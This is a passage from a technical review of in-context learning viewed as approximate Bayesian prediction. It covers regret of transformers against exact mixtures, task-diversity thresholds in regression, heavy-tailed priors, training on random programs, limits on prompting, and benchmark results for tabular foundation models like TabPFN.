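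LSTMs do very well on other state-tracking tasks. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained networks on sequences of up to 20 steps and tested them on longer ones. The LSTM made no errors on the longer sequences, while the accuracy of a transformer that wrote out its intermediate steps fell from 99 per cent to zero as the length increased. The LSTM could store the rule for updating the state in its weights because the rule was the same in every sequence. In the hidden Markov task, the rule changed with every sequence, so the network had to get it from the description at the start.

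These results make it hard to rank architectures in general. An architecture may be able to represent the right method and still not learn it. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) proves that, with the right weights, a simplified Mamba network can match the optimal estimator for simple Markov chains at every length. Training may not find those weights, and a test at the training length may not show whether it has.

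### A theorem for sequences of varying length

*Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) proves a limited guarantee for transformers trained on sequences of many different lengths. It bounds their prediction error with constants that do not depend on the lengths, and the lengths need not have a maximum.

The bound shrinks slowly with network size. Its first term is a power of (log log p)/(log p), where p measures the size of the network. When p increases from a billion to a trillion, this ratio falls only from 0.15 to 0.12. A second term falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training sequences, and the theorem also includes a term for imperfect optimisation.

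This theorem limits only the average error over the training distribution of lengths, so a network could still fail on lengths that are rare in training. It gives no limit for lengths that never occur in training.

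## Predicting a network's errors from its training distribution

Most of the experiments so far measured a network's errors after they occurred. But the part of the regret due to the training prior is the exact mixture's regret, which a researcher can calculate without a network. If the network follows the mixture closely on the changed data, this calculation also predicts the network's errors.

Feder and Urbanke tested this idea in October 2026. They worked out how the mixture for the training prior would perform on several kinds of data, then measured how small transformers with fixed weights performed on the same data.

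### A source made of two chains

Their main source has 64 tokens, each encoding a pair of numbers (u, v) between 1 and 8. The two numbers follow independent Markov chains, so each number's next value depends only on its own current value. The encoding is the same in every training sequence, but the transition probabilities of both chains are new each time.

A predictor that uses this structure has to learn two 8 × 8 matrices, which together contain 112 free probabilities, while one that treats the 64 tokens as unrelated has to learn 4,032. The mixture over these product sources therefore learns much faster.

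A setting called depth controls how predictable each chain is. At depth 1, all sets of next-symbol probabilities are equally likely. At greater depths, a few symbols tend to get most of the probability. Training used depths from 1 to 8.

The main transformer had two layers and 544,000 parameters and was trained on 6.4 million sequences. On ordinary product sources, its regret after 1,024 tokens was within 0.01 bits of the mixture's.

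### Permuted labels

For the first test, Feder and Urbanke shuffled the labels of the 64 tokens at random and kept the new labels for the whole sequence. The source remained exactly as predictable as before, but the pairs given by the old encoding no longer followed two independent chains.

For example, suppose a source uses four tokens (00, 01, 10 and 11), where the first digit alternates between 0 and 1 and the second is a fair coin toss. A predictor that treats the digits separately soon learns the alternation and loses only 1 bit per token, for the coin. If the tokens starting with 0 are relabelled as 00 and 11, and those starting with 1 as 01 and 10, the digits match on every second token. Each digit on its own then looks like a fair coin, so the same predictor loses 2 bits per token, however much data it receives.

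In the general case, the mixture settles on the two chains that fit the data best. The best forecast of the next u from the current u has an average loss of H(U′ | U), the conditional entropy, and the same holds for v. A predictor with the true probabilities would lose only H(U′, V′ | U, V). The regret that remains is therefore

R∞ = H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V).

R∞ is zero with the original labels but usually positive with permuted ones. More data cannot remove this error because the mixture gives weight only to pairs of independent chains. A simple predictor that counts token transitions would eventually learn the permuted source, since it is still a Markov chain on 64 tokens.

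The table gives the results in bits per token, with both chains at the same depth.

| | Depth 1 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss | 4.955 | 3.108 |
| Mixture's loss in the long run | 5.921 | 5.345 |
| Remaining regret, R∞ | 0.966 | 2.237 |
| Mixture's regret after 1,024 tokens | 1.039 | 2.299 |
| Transformer's regret after 1,024 tokens | 1.040 | 2.309 |

Guessing evenly among 64 tokens loses 6 bits. At depth 4, the mixture loses only slightly less, although a loss of 3.1 bits is possible on this source. Its regret after 1,024 tokens is a little above R∞ because the mixture has not quite converged.

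Two larger transformers with four layers had regrets of 2.300 and 2.305 bits, so the extra capacity made almost no difference by the end of the sequence. It helped more earlier on. After 32 tokens, the two-layer network's regret was 0.209 bits above the mixture's, and both four-layer networks reduced that gap to about 0.062 bits. The larger networks removed most of the error from imperfect imitation but not the error from the prior.

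### New chains in mid-sequence

In the second test, the labels stayed the same, but one or both chains got new transition probabilities after 256 tokens. The predictors received no signal of the change.

The mixture's forecast for a pair is the product of its forecasts for u and v. Logarithms turn products into sums, so its regret on the pair is the sum of its regrets on the two numbers. If a is the expected regret on a number whose chain stays the same and b is the expected regret on one whose chain changes, the total is 2a with no change, a + b with one change and 2b with two. Changing one chain therefore adds b − a to the expected regret at every later token, and changing both adds exactly twice as much.

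After 1,024 tokens at depth 4, the regrets in bits were as follows.

| New chains | Mixture | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| One | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Two | 0.417 | 0.416 |

The predicted extra regret for two new chains, 0.345 bits (0.350 measured), is twice the transformer's own extra regret for one, so this comparison doesn't test whether the increase is as large as the mixture's. Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that treats the two numbers separately and in the same way would show the doubling. The close agreement between the columns of the table is stronger evidence, because it also depends on how quickly the predictor revises its forecasts after the change.

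The mixture and the transformer were both slow to recover after the switch. The mixture's prior rules out changes in the source, so the first 256 tokens still influence its forecasts. On unchanged sources of this depth, both predictors needed about 725 tokens to reach a regret of 0.1 bits. A predictor that discarded the earlier tokens at the switch would therefore reach 0.1 bits by about token 981, but the transformer's regret was still 0.4 bits at token 1,024.

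### Two tests on familiar sources

The mixture also predicts more specific behaviour on data from the training family. Feder and Urbanke tested this with a source in which each sequence has its own ranking of the 64 tokens from common to rare. The ranking affects the probabilities of what follows every token, but those probabilities also vary randomly from token to token.

When a token appears for the first time, the sequence contains no evidence about what follows it, but the earlier tokens still help prediction by showing which tokens are common. After 64 tokens at depth 1, the mixture's forecasts in these cases were 0.799 bits better than a uniform guess, and an eight-layer transformer's were 0.793 bits better. These figures come from only 59 sequences, but the gap between the mixture and the transformer was below 0.015 bits in all 12 combinations of depth and length.

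A control source had no common ranking, so earlier tokens gave no useful information about a new one. A transformer trained on it guessed almost evenly, as the mixture does, and lost less than 0.001 bits relative to the mixture. A predictor that used the overall token counts lost about 0.34 bits.

The other test concerned copying, which means raising the probability of whichever token followed the current one the last time it appeared. Copying helps only if the next token depends on the current one. At depth 0 in the ranked source it does not, so copying can only make predictions worse.

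To measure the value of copying, Feder and Urbanke trained a second transformer on the same sequences with their tokens shuffled. It could learn how common each token was but not what followed it. After 64 tokens at depth 3, the normally trained network's loss was 0.263 bits lower than the shuffled one's. The corresponding difference for exact Bayesian predictors was 0.262 bits.

At depth 0, the difference was negative for the exact predictor and both transformers, as expected. After 32 tokens, the ability to copy increased the exact predictor's loss by 0.031 bits and the transformers' losses by 0.061 and 0.067 bits. The forecast was therefore correct about when copying would hurt but underestimated the size of the effect by about half.

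### Where the forecasts miss

The predictions of the error were also less accurate for the network trained on coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8. When Feder and Urbanke gave this network a coin of bias 0.4, the mixture settled on the 0.2 coin and had a regret of 0.151 bits per toss, while the network's regret was 0.130 bits per toss after 256 tosses. If the network gave heads a probability of 0.212 instead of 0.2, that would be enough to explain the difference.

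Another test switched the bias from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. It takes about 128 more tosses for heads to catch up with tails, and the mixture's regret stays close to 1.2 bits per toss until shortly before then. The network's regret was 0.174 bits lower than the mixture's at toss 228, but 0.031 bits higher at toss 256. By contrast, a network trained on all biases stayed within 0.009 bits of its own mixture throughout these tests.

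The likely reason is that coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8 almost never produce sequences as balanced as these, while training on all biases often includes them. The permuted labels may have caused less trouble because the separate counts for u and v still looked like those of ordinary chains.

Networks can also do much better than the exact Bayesian predictor on tasks outside the prior, as Goddard, Smith and colleagues found in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025). They trained transformers on linear functions whose coefficients pointed in a limited range of directions. For a function outside that range, the exact predictor can do no better than choose the closest function inside it. Some of the transformers had a much lower error, which was possible only because they had not learned the exact predictor.

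Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, also found two kinds of behaviour in small transformers. On training tasks, the networks behaved like the mixture. On new tasks, they could often rely directly on statistics of the context if training had included enough different tasks. A network's true error can therefore be higher or lower than a forecast from the prior.

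### Errors that an exact algorithm would share

Where the forecasts hold, they change how a developer should respond to a failure. The regret of 2.3 bits on permuted labels does not show that training went wrong, because an exact algorithm with the same prior would have almost the same regret, even though it has a proved bound for every product source.

The developer can also discover the problem in advance, since calculating R∞ requires only the transition probabilities of the test source. If the result is unacceptable, the remedy is a broader prior, which can add little loss for an exact mixture. Feder and Urbanke also trained networks on an equal mix of three source families, two of which can produce almost any transition matrix. Not knowing which family a sequence comes from adds at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to the exact mixture's total loss over the sequence, while relying on the wrong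 family can add more than that on every token. Feder and Urbanke did not test the networks trained on this mix with permuted labels, so the benefit for a real network remains a prediction.

### When the mixture is out of reach

Predicting errors this way requires computing the mixture, which is hard even for small sources. In one experiment, the encoding of the pairs was hidden and changed with every sequence. With only 16 tokens, computing the exact mixture meant averaging over 259,459,200 possible encodings. With 64 tokens and two hidden numbers from 1 to 8, there would be about 4 × 10⁷⁹ encodings.

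All the evidence comes from synthetic sources with at most 64 symbols and networks with at most 26 million parameters. The two-layer product network was trained once and the four-layer version twice. Even when a network's loss closely matches the mixture's, the network may not carry out the mixture's calculation internally.

None of the tests went beyond the training length. For longer sequences, *Universal priors* (2026) proposes comparing transformers with a modified Bayesian predictor, which raises the probability of the data to a power α when it updates its weights.

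Feder and Urbanke nevertheless extrapolate to language models, though these conclusions are untested. They expect a wrong assumption about unfamiliar text to keep making a model's predictions worse however long the prompt is. They also expect the model to adapt to a change within a text as slowly as a predictor that assumes no change. They expect the comparison with a mixture to no longer hold when the training data are not fresh samples from a stable set of sources.

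If the prior is unknown, it may be possible to estimate it from the network itself. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) let a transformer generate long sequences of coin tosses from an empty prompt and recorded the share of heads in each. The distribution of these shares approximates the prior that the network has learned. For a network trained on all biases equally, this distribution was close to uniform. When the prompt contained 5 heads and 27 tails, the distribution closely matched the exact Bayesian posterior. The method also works for simple regression and Markov chains, where a long sequence reveals the task. The equivalent for ordinary text is unclear.

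### What a prompt can change

The prior also limits how far a prompt can adapt a trained network to a new task. For an exact mixture, a prompt is additional data, which can shift weight between training tasks but can't give weight to a task that has none. Genewein and colleagues used this in 2025 to work out which targets a prompt can reach.

| Target | Can a prompt make the exact mixture optimal? |
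|---|---|
| One task from the training prior | Yes, if the prompt is long enough |
| A mixture of several training tasks | Usually not |
| A task that requires forecasts unlike those for any training task | No |

They tested the first two cases on an LSTM and a transformer trained on coins of every bias. For a single coin of bias 0.2, they tried all 64 possible prompts of six tosses, and none made the networks optimal, because six tosses are too few to establish the bias. After one head and five tails, for example, the exact forecast for heads is 0.25, and each new toss still shifts it noticeably.

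A soft prompt of the same length did succeed. Its vectors are tuned by training and need not correspond to any possible toss. With this prompt, both networks were optimal for the 50 tosses used in tuning and only slightly worse at 200.

The second target was an equal mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. Even soft prompts of 6 or 25 vectors did not reach the optimum on this target. The optimal predictor must put all its probability on two separate biases. But with a uniform prior, the probability distribution over biases has a single peak after any sequence of tosses, and a longer prompt only makes that peak narrower. Retraining all the network's weights did reach the optimum.

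The theory does not strictly cover soft prompts, because they could not occur as data. One soft prompt made an untrained transformer predict the two-coin mixture almost optimally for 50 tosses, although its predictions quickly got worse after that. It is therefore unclear how far soft prompts can exceed the limits on ordinary prompts.

Even when a prompt can work, the best one may look nothing like the target task. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, considered a predictor trained on coins of bias 0.2 and 0.7. The best prompt for the 0.7 coin is all 1s, because each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of that coin by 3.5, while each 0 cuts them by more than half. Ten tosses with seven 1s give odds of about 340 to 1, but ten 1s give about 276,000 to 1. If the target coin has bias 0.6, which the prior rules out, the exact mixture eventually settles on the 0.7 coin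 after any prompt and loses about 0.03 bits per toss.

Similarly, no sequence of tokens could prompt the mixture over product sources to avoid its long-run loss on permuted labels. Solomonoff's mixture does not have this limitation, because it includes every computable source. Genewein and colleagues show that a prompt can bring its predictions as close as desired to those of any computable target over a fixed number of future symbols. Their construction uses longer and longer samples from the target, so the prompt may have to be extremely long. Whether a short prompt would be enough is an open problem.

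## How the breadth of training tasks affects performance on new ones

Some of the regression networks in the last section did much better on new tasks than the exact mixture for their training prior. This advantage depends on how many different tasks the training data contain and how widely those tasks are spread. Researchers have studied both factors by changing the training prior while keeping the test tasks the same.

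### A limited list of regression tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early result. Each task is a list of eight coefficients. Each example has eight random inputs and one output. To produce the output, each input is multiplied by its coefficient, and the products are added together with noise that has a variance of 0.25. A transformer predicts up to 16 outputs in a row, each from the examples before it.

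Before training, the researchers drew M tasks from a normal distribution, with M ranging up to about a million. Every training sequence used one of these tasks, with new inputs and noise. The test tasks were new draws from the same distribution, whatever the value of M.

Two exact predictors serve as references. The first is the mixture over the M training tasks, which is the best possible predictor for the training data. It averages the M coefficient lists and gives task i a weight proportional to

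exp(−Sᵢ/(2σ²)),

where Sᵢ is the task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The second is ridge regression, which is the best possible predictor for the full normal distribution. Its estimate of the coefficients is

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs, y contains the outputs and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression can arrive at any coefficients, while the mixture can only average the ones on its list.

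Suppose there is a single input and the training tasks are lines through the origin with slopes 1 and 3. If a new task has slope 1.6, the mixture settles on slope 1. For inputs with variance 1, its excess squared error stays at 0.36 however many examples it receives. The ridge estimate approaches 1.6, so its excess error goes to zero.

### The threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error was close to the mixture's. It predicted the training tasks almost optimally and new tasks badly, as if the training tasks were the only ones that existed. With more training tasks, its error on new ones fell much faster than the mixture's. At 32,768 training tasks, it did as well as ridge regression, even on new tasks far from any training task.

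Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the number of training sequences without adding any tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra training moved the network's predictions away from ridge regression and closer to the mixture over those tasks, as one would expect. But with 32,768 tasks or more, it moved them closer to ridge regression, although each of the 32,768 tasks had already appeared about 3,900 times.

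A network that matches ridge regression has a higher loss on its training tasks than the mixture does, so its approximation gap is larger than necessary. This larger gap makes it perform better on new tasks.

### Why missing the optimum helps

The mixture's long-run error on a new task is the squared distance between that task's coefficients and those of the nearest training task. For a typical new task with eight coefficients, this error is about 4 with 64 training tasks, which is half the variance of the correct answers. With 32,768 training tasks, it falls to about 0.8. Ridge regression has an excess error of only about 0.3 after 15 examples, and more examples would reduce it further.

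Adding tasks improves the mixture slowly. Halving the squared distance takes 16 times as many tasks with eight coefficients, and 65,536 times as many with 32. The transformer's threshold rose much more slowly, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with eight coefficients to 2¹⁶ with 32. The part of the error that comes from the prior remains large, but the network's departure from the mixture cancels most of it.

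It is less clear why training produces this departure. A network may simply be unable to store tens of thousands of tasks precisely. This would fit the finding that a smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. But imprecise storage does not seem to explain all of it. Raventós and colleagues also tested a blurred mixture, which replaces each training task with a small normal distribution around it. Even with the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, the mixture did worse than the transformer.

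Below the threshold, longer training can worsen performance on new tasks. The smaller transformer's predictions on these tasks first approached those of ridge regression and later moved away, while it improved on the training tasks. Stopping early would have helped, but a developer watching only the training loss would have had no reason to stop. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse overall.

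*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the change from memorising to generalising as very robust. The change appeared in both linear regression and predicting draws of balls from urns, although the evidence comes from sequences like those in training. The number of training tasks at which it occurs varies widely between experiments, so the threshold of about 2¹⁵ tasks doesn't apply generally.

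### Leaving out a region of tasks

The new tasks in the 2023 experiments came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, so there were training tasks on every side of them. Goddard and colleagues made the test harder by leaving a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task's ten coefficients formed a vector of length 1, so tasks differed only in the vector's direction. All the training directions lay within a chosen angle of a central one. They trained 12 transformers, with angles from 15° to 180° (every direction), and gave them prompts of 50 examples.

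With angles below about 120°, the transformers did well only on directions inside the training region. From about 120° upward, their error was low in every direction, including those almost opposite the centre. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 raised the threshold to about 135°.

The table shows how much of the task space each angle covers. The last column gives the squared error of the training task closest to a test task at 175°, which is the lowest error the exact mixture can achieve. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1.

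| Largest training angle | Directions covered, 10 coefficients | Directions covered, 3 coefficients | Error of the closest training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 15% | 3.3 |
| 90° | 50% | 50% | 1.8 |
| 120° | 94% | 75% | 0.85 |
| 135° | 99% | 85% | 0.47 |

With ten coefficients, a threshold of about 120° means that the transformers had to train on about 94 per cent of all directions before they could handle the remaining 6 per cent. This makes the result less impressive than the angle suggests. But the threshold was also close to 120° with three coefficients, where the training region covers only 75 per cent of directions, so the angle seems to matter more than the share of tasks covered. Transformers with two, three and ten layers all had about the same threshold.

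Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 transformers, varying both the number of training tasks and the angle that set the width of the region they came from. With too few tasks, a transformer failed even on new tasks inside the training region. With many tasks from a narrow region, it did well inside the region and badly outside. It did well everywhere only with many tasks spread over a wide region. Here, 2,048 tasks were enough, far fewer than the threshold Raventós and colleagues found for their larger network.

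Broader training also has a disadvantage when the prompt contains only a few examples. In that case, transformers trained on angles up to about 90° did better on their own tasks than least squares, a standard method that assumes nothing about the coefficients, while transformers trained above the threshold did only about as well as least squares. A narrow prior makes up for missing examples when it is right, as the two-coin prior did for coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8.

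### Combining separate groups of tasks

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, proved which new tasks a much simpler network can handle, one with a single attention layer and no softmax. Given many examples, the network in effect estimates the new task's coefficients, then removes any part of the estimate that lies outside the span of the training tasks. The span contains every list of coefficients made by scaling training tasks and adding them together.

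Suppose all the training tasks lie in one flat subspace, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. If the test tasks come from a subspace tilted by an angle θ, the network's excess error in the long run is

r · sin²θ,

where r is the number of dimensions of the subspace and also the variance of the correct answers before noise. The network thus loses 25 per cent of this variance at 30° and all of it at 90°. More examples cannot help, because the network has learned to discard the directions that it would need.

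The result changes if the training tasks come from two such subspaces at right angles. Each training task still lies entirely in one subspace or the other, so tasks that combine the two have zero probability in training. Yet the excess error on these combined tasks falls below any chosen level δ, provided that the training prompts contain more than

(2(r + σ²) + 1)(r/δ − 1)

examples and the test prompts are at least as long. For five-dimensional subspaces without noise, 100 examples are enough to bring the error below 10 per cent of the variance. With K subspaces, K replaces the 2 in the formula, so four subspaces require 190 examples.

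An exact mixture would do worse here on noisy data. Under its prior, every task belongs to just one of the subspaces, so it would settle on the nearer one. On a task 30° away from that subspace, it would lose 25 per cent of the variance. The one-layer network avoids this loss because it is too simple to represent the restriction to one subspace.

Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a six-layer GPT-2 model, although it could represent more complicated rules. They also trained GPT-2 on multiples of three cosine waves, using only one wave in each prompt. The model then accurately predicted weighted averages of the three waves, although it had never seen such an average in training. A model trained on a single wave did badly on these averages. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that using several groups of tasks can also make training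 faster, because the network first learns what the groups have in common and then learns their differences much more quickly.

Goddard and colleagues found that a network can fail on tasks within the span of its training tasks, contrary to what the earlier results suggest. Directions within 15° of a central one span all ten dimensions, yet transformers trained on such a narrow region failed outside it. A deep network can probably learn a more specialised method than a single linear layer can. The span may still limit which tasks a network can handle. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all the training tasks.

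Variety in the coefficients may also do little to help a model handle other kinds of change. Goddard and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which transformers failed when the distribution of inputs changed, or when a different kind of function linked inputs to outputs. They suspect the first failure came from too little variety in the training inputs, and their own tests gave some noisy support for this.

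### Heavy-tailed training priors

A training prior can also give distant tasks a small probability instead of excluding them. A heavy-tailed prior gives these tasks far more probability than a normal distribution with the same variance. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) proved one result in favour of heavy tails and another against them.

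The favourable result concerns the exact mixture. After T examples, the mixture gives weight to a range of tasks that fit the data. The average divergence of these tasks from the true task θ* is at most a constant times

log(1/π(θ*))/T,

plus a term that hardly depends on the prior. Here π(θ*) is the prior's density at the true task. The table gives log(1/π(θ*)), in natural logarithms, for tasks with a single coefficient. It compares a normal prior with a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. Both have a variance of 1.

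| Distance of the task from the centre | Normal prior | Student-t prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

The normal prior is slightly better than the Student-t prior at distances of 1 and 2, but at a distance of 10 its bound takes about five times as many examples to reach the same level.

The unfavourable result concerns networks trained on a finite number of tasks, N. It gives an upper bound on how much a network's average loss on the whole prior can exceed its average loss on the training data. The bound shrinks as 1/√N, but heavy tails make it larger. When δ is small, a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ includes a factor of δ^(−1/q), where q is smaller for heavier tails. With 1,000 tasks and 99 per cent confidence, this factor is 10 for a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom (q = 2) and 1.7 for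 one with ten (q = 9). If the rest of the bound stayed the same, the first prior would need about 36 times as many tasks to match the second.

Both theorems give upper limits, so they don't prove that real errors follow the same trade-off. Azizian and Hasan therefore trained transformers on regression tasks with eight coefficients, using Student-t and normal priors of equal variance. The test tasks came from a normal distribution whose centre they shifted from zero by the same amount in every coefficient. A shift of 1 in each coefficient moves the centre a distance of 2.8.

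When every training step used new tasks, the normal prior gave the lowest error for small shifts, while priors with heavier tails did better for large ones. With few training tasks, the heavier tails lost this advantage. In a second experiment, the data came from a randomly moving quantity that tends to return to an average value. Priors with heavy tails again helped with large shifts, and they did only slightly worse on ordinary tasks.

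The number of training tasks matters more when each value depends strongly on distant past values. In a third experiment, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error on unshifted tasks when this dependence was strongest, but made almost no difference when it was weakest.

Increasing the variance of a normal prior raises its density at distant tasks, which improves the bound for the exact mixture there. In Azizian and Hasan's experiments, however, a larger variance made predictions worse on ordinary tasks and had no visible effect on shifted ones, which does not fit the theory well. They also tried giving rare tasks more weight during training, similar to the weighting that follows from Li and Teng's theorem, but the gains under large shifts were small. The shape of the prior clearly matters, but its density at the test task is not enough to predict a trained network's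 error.

### Training on random programs

The broadest training prior in these experiments comes from random computer programs. As an earlier section described, Grau-Moya and colleagues used such programs to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They generated the data in three steps:

1. Write a program by choosing instructions at random from a set of seven. These move along a memory tape of 200 cells, raise or lower the value in a cell, repeat a section of the program, or output the current value.
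2. Run the program while writing it, and stop after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols.
3. Train a network to predict the output one symbol at a time, without showing it the program.

The language skips unmatched loop brackets, so every random program can run. Most random programs produce little of interest, so the researchers adjusted the probabilities of the instructions, which increased the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They also proved that such an adjustment does not remove any computable source from the ideal, unlimited prior, provided that every possible beginning of a program keeps a nonzero probability.

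Researchers trained recurrent networks and transformers of three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. Larger networks had lower regret on new programs, and longer programs were harder to predict. The researchers then tested the networks on two kinds of data outside the training distribution.

On the 15 algorithmic tasks also used in the length tests, the transformers benefited most from training on programs, but Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the benefit as only a "small increase in accuracy". For binary Markov sources, they retrained the LSTMs and transformers on programs with a two-symbol output. This time the LSTMs transferred best.

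On the Markov sources, the networks beat a baseline that gives both symbols equal probability. This shows that they learned something useful from random programs, but it does not show that training on a broad set of programs is better than training on a narrow one. Testing that would require comparing them with networks trained on fewer kinds of program, like the comparisons Raventós and colleagues made for regression.

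Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks would eventually learn any computable pattern, a property called universality. Their convergence results assume unlimited training data and a network that reaches the exact optimum. The ideal predictor would also need unlimited time, while the programs in the experiments stopped after 1,000 steps. Even imitating these programs could require a network with about 1,000 layers, unless it found shortcuts. The researchers add that random programs don't necessarily give much probability to tasks people care about.

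It is also hard to tell how closely the networks approached Solomonoff's predictor, because nobody can compute its exact loss. The researchers instead calculated an upper bound on that loss from shortened versions of the programs that produced the data. Every network's loss was below this bound, but the bound is loose.

Researchers disagree about what can be inferred from a low loss about how a network makes its predictions. In their 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models may be among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff's predictor so far. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that strong compression does not show that a network favours explanations with short programs. Any good predictor exploits visible statistical patterns, and this alone can lower the loss. A more informative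 test would use sequences that have random-looking symbol frequencies but come from a short program, because a network that relied only on frequencies would fail on them.

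## Meta-learned systems in use, where the best possible answer is unknown

As with the networks trained on random programs, nobody can compute the best possible loss for many meta-learned systems in practical use. Their real inputs also never come exactly from the training prior. Two well-studied examples are networks that predict a missing column in a table and networks that estimate the settings of a scientific simulator. Developers train both mainly on artificial data, and users supply real data.

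When the best possible answer is unknown, researchers compare a system with rival methods. This helps a user choose between them, but even the best of them may be far from optimal. For example, the KT estimator and PTW both do no better than guessing on the sequence 010101…, so the better of the two would still do far worse than context tree weighting.

### Training on artificial tables

TabPFN is a family of transformers for tables, made by Prior Labs. A user supplies rows with known labels, such as past borrowers and whether they repaid, and new rows without labels. The network predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. Each table is a task, and the labelled rows are the context. Researchers call such a model a prior-data fitted network.

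Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes how the company generates a training table:

1. Choose the number of rows and columns at random.
2. Draw a random graph of causes and effects, in which each node is a variable.
3. Fill in the nodes that have no causes, then compute every other node from its causes, using randomly chosen formulas and noise.
4. Pick some nodes as features and another as the label.
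5. Post-process the finished table.

The prior also includes tables whose variables change over time, and tasks in which the rows to predict differ systematically from the labelled ones. Some kinds of shift are therefore part of this network's training distribution. Training used more than 8 trillion tokens and no real tables.

According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which presents a rival model, such a network works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those drawn from the prior. But nobody knows what weight the prior gives to a particular real table, so users can't calculate the bounds from earlier sections and have to rely on benchmarks.

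### Scores against rival methods

TabArena, a standard benchmark, has 51 real datasets with up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 won over 80 per cent of comparisons there with tuned versions of three popular methods based on decision trees. It won 56 per cent of comparisons with AutoGluon, which spent four hours tuning and combining many models.

Benchmarks often convert such wins into Elo ratings, as in chess. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its model leads Google's TabFM by 84 points, which corresponds to winning about 62 per cent of comparisons. Elo ignores the size of each win, but another measure, improvability, compares a method's error with that of the best method tested on the same data. A method that beat every rival on every dataset would score a perfect 0 per cent, even if a much better predictor were possible.

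TabArena splits its data at random, so the test rows resemble the labelled ones. BeyondArena, a benchmark introduced in *Beyond IID* (2026), adds harder tests. It contains 142 datasets selected from 1,128 candidates. In some, the test rows come from a later period than the labelled rows. In others, they come from a group absent from the labelled rows, such as a new hospital or country.

At least one pretrained tabular network was clearly better than all the conventional methods on half of the datasets and matched the best of them on another 20 per cent. Conventional methods were clearly better on 42 datasets. The pretrained networks did worse on data that change over time, mostly because those datasets were larger. Of the temporal datasets, 57 per cent had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8 per cent of the others. In a statistical analysis that separated the factors, only very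 large size and unfamiliar groups predicted a worse rank for the best pretrained network.

This finding doesn't show that change over time is harmless, because it concerns only ranks, which would stay the same if a change doubled every method's error. The ranks also depend on choices by the benchmark's designers. For some grouped data, they removed the column that identifies the group, and TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better when they left it in. On two grouped datasets, the model rankings under random splits had correlations of only 0.49 and 0.60 with the original rankings.

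Three months later, Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned conventional neural networks still led on grouped, temporal and large datasets, though TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals on grouped and temporal datasets with up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs departed from the benchmark's usual procedure by giving its models the group identifier on some grouped data. Several of the benchmark's creators work for Prior Labs.

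The company had adjusted its prior towards grouped data, but it had also doubled the network's width and changed how the network encodes each cell, so we can't tell from the better score how much the new prior helped. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) makes the same objection to an earlier release, TabPFN v2, which also changed the prior and the architecture together.

### Rows from another time or population

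A more direct way to measure the effect of a shift is to test the same model on both familiar and shifted rows. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tests nine pretrained networks this way on three datasets and scores each by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

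The drop in AUC ranged from 0.003 for predicting who votes in the southern United States from data on other regions to 0.060 for predicting high lead levels in children's blood. In the lead task, the shifted rows came from households at a different poverty level. The paper describes a drop for every network, although its summary of the results includes some small gains.

Loza and colleagues also conclude that training on real tables doesn't make a network more robust. This comparison is unreliable because they count the TabPFN models as trained on real data, but Prior Labs trained both TabPFN-2.5 and TabPFN-3 only on synthetic tables.

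A drop in AUC is hard to interpret even when it is measured correctly. If lead levels are harder to predict in the new population, even the best possible predictor would have a lower AUC there. With coins, the researcher could subtract this unavoidable loss, but nobody knows how large it is for blood tests.

Change over time can also make the context, the labelled rows given to the network, misleading. *TabDivER* (2026) studies a method for selecting these rows. On six industrial datasets split by time, old rows could closely resemble a new row but carry outdated labels. The method raised the accuracy of TabPFN v2 from 84.4 to 85.0 per cent, but lowered that of TabICL, a similar network, from 86.0 to 85.6 per cent.

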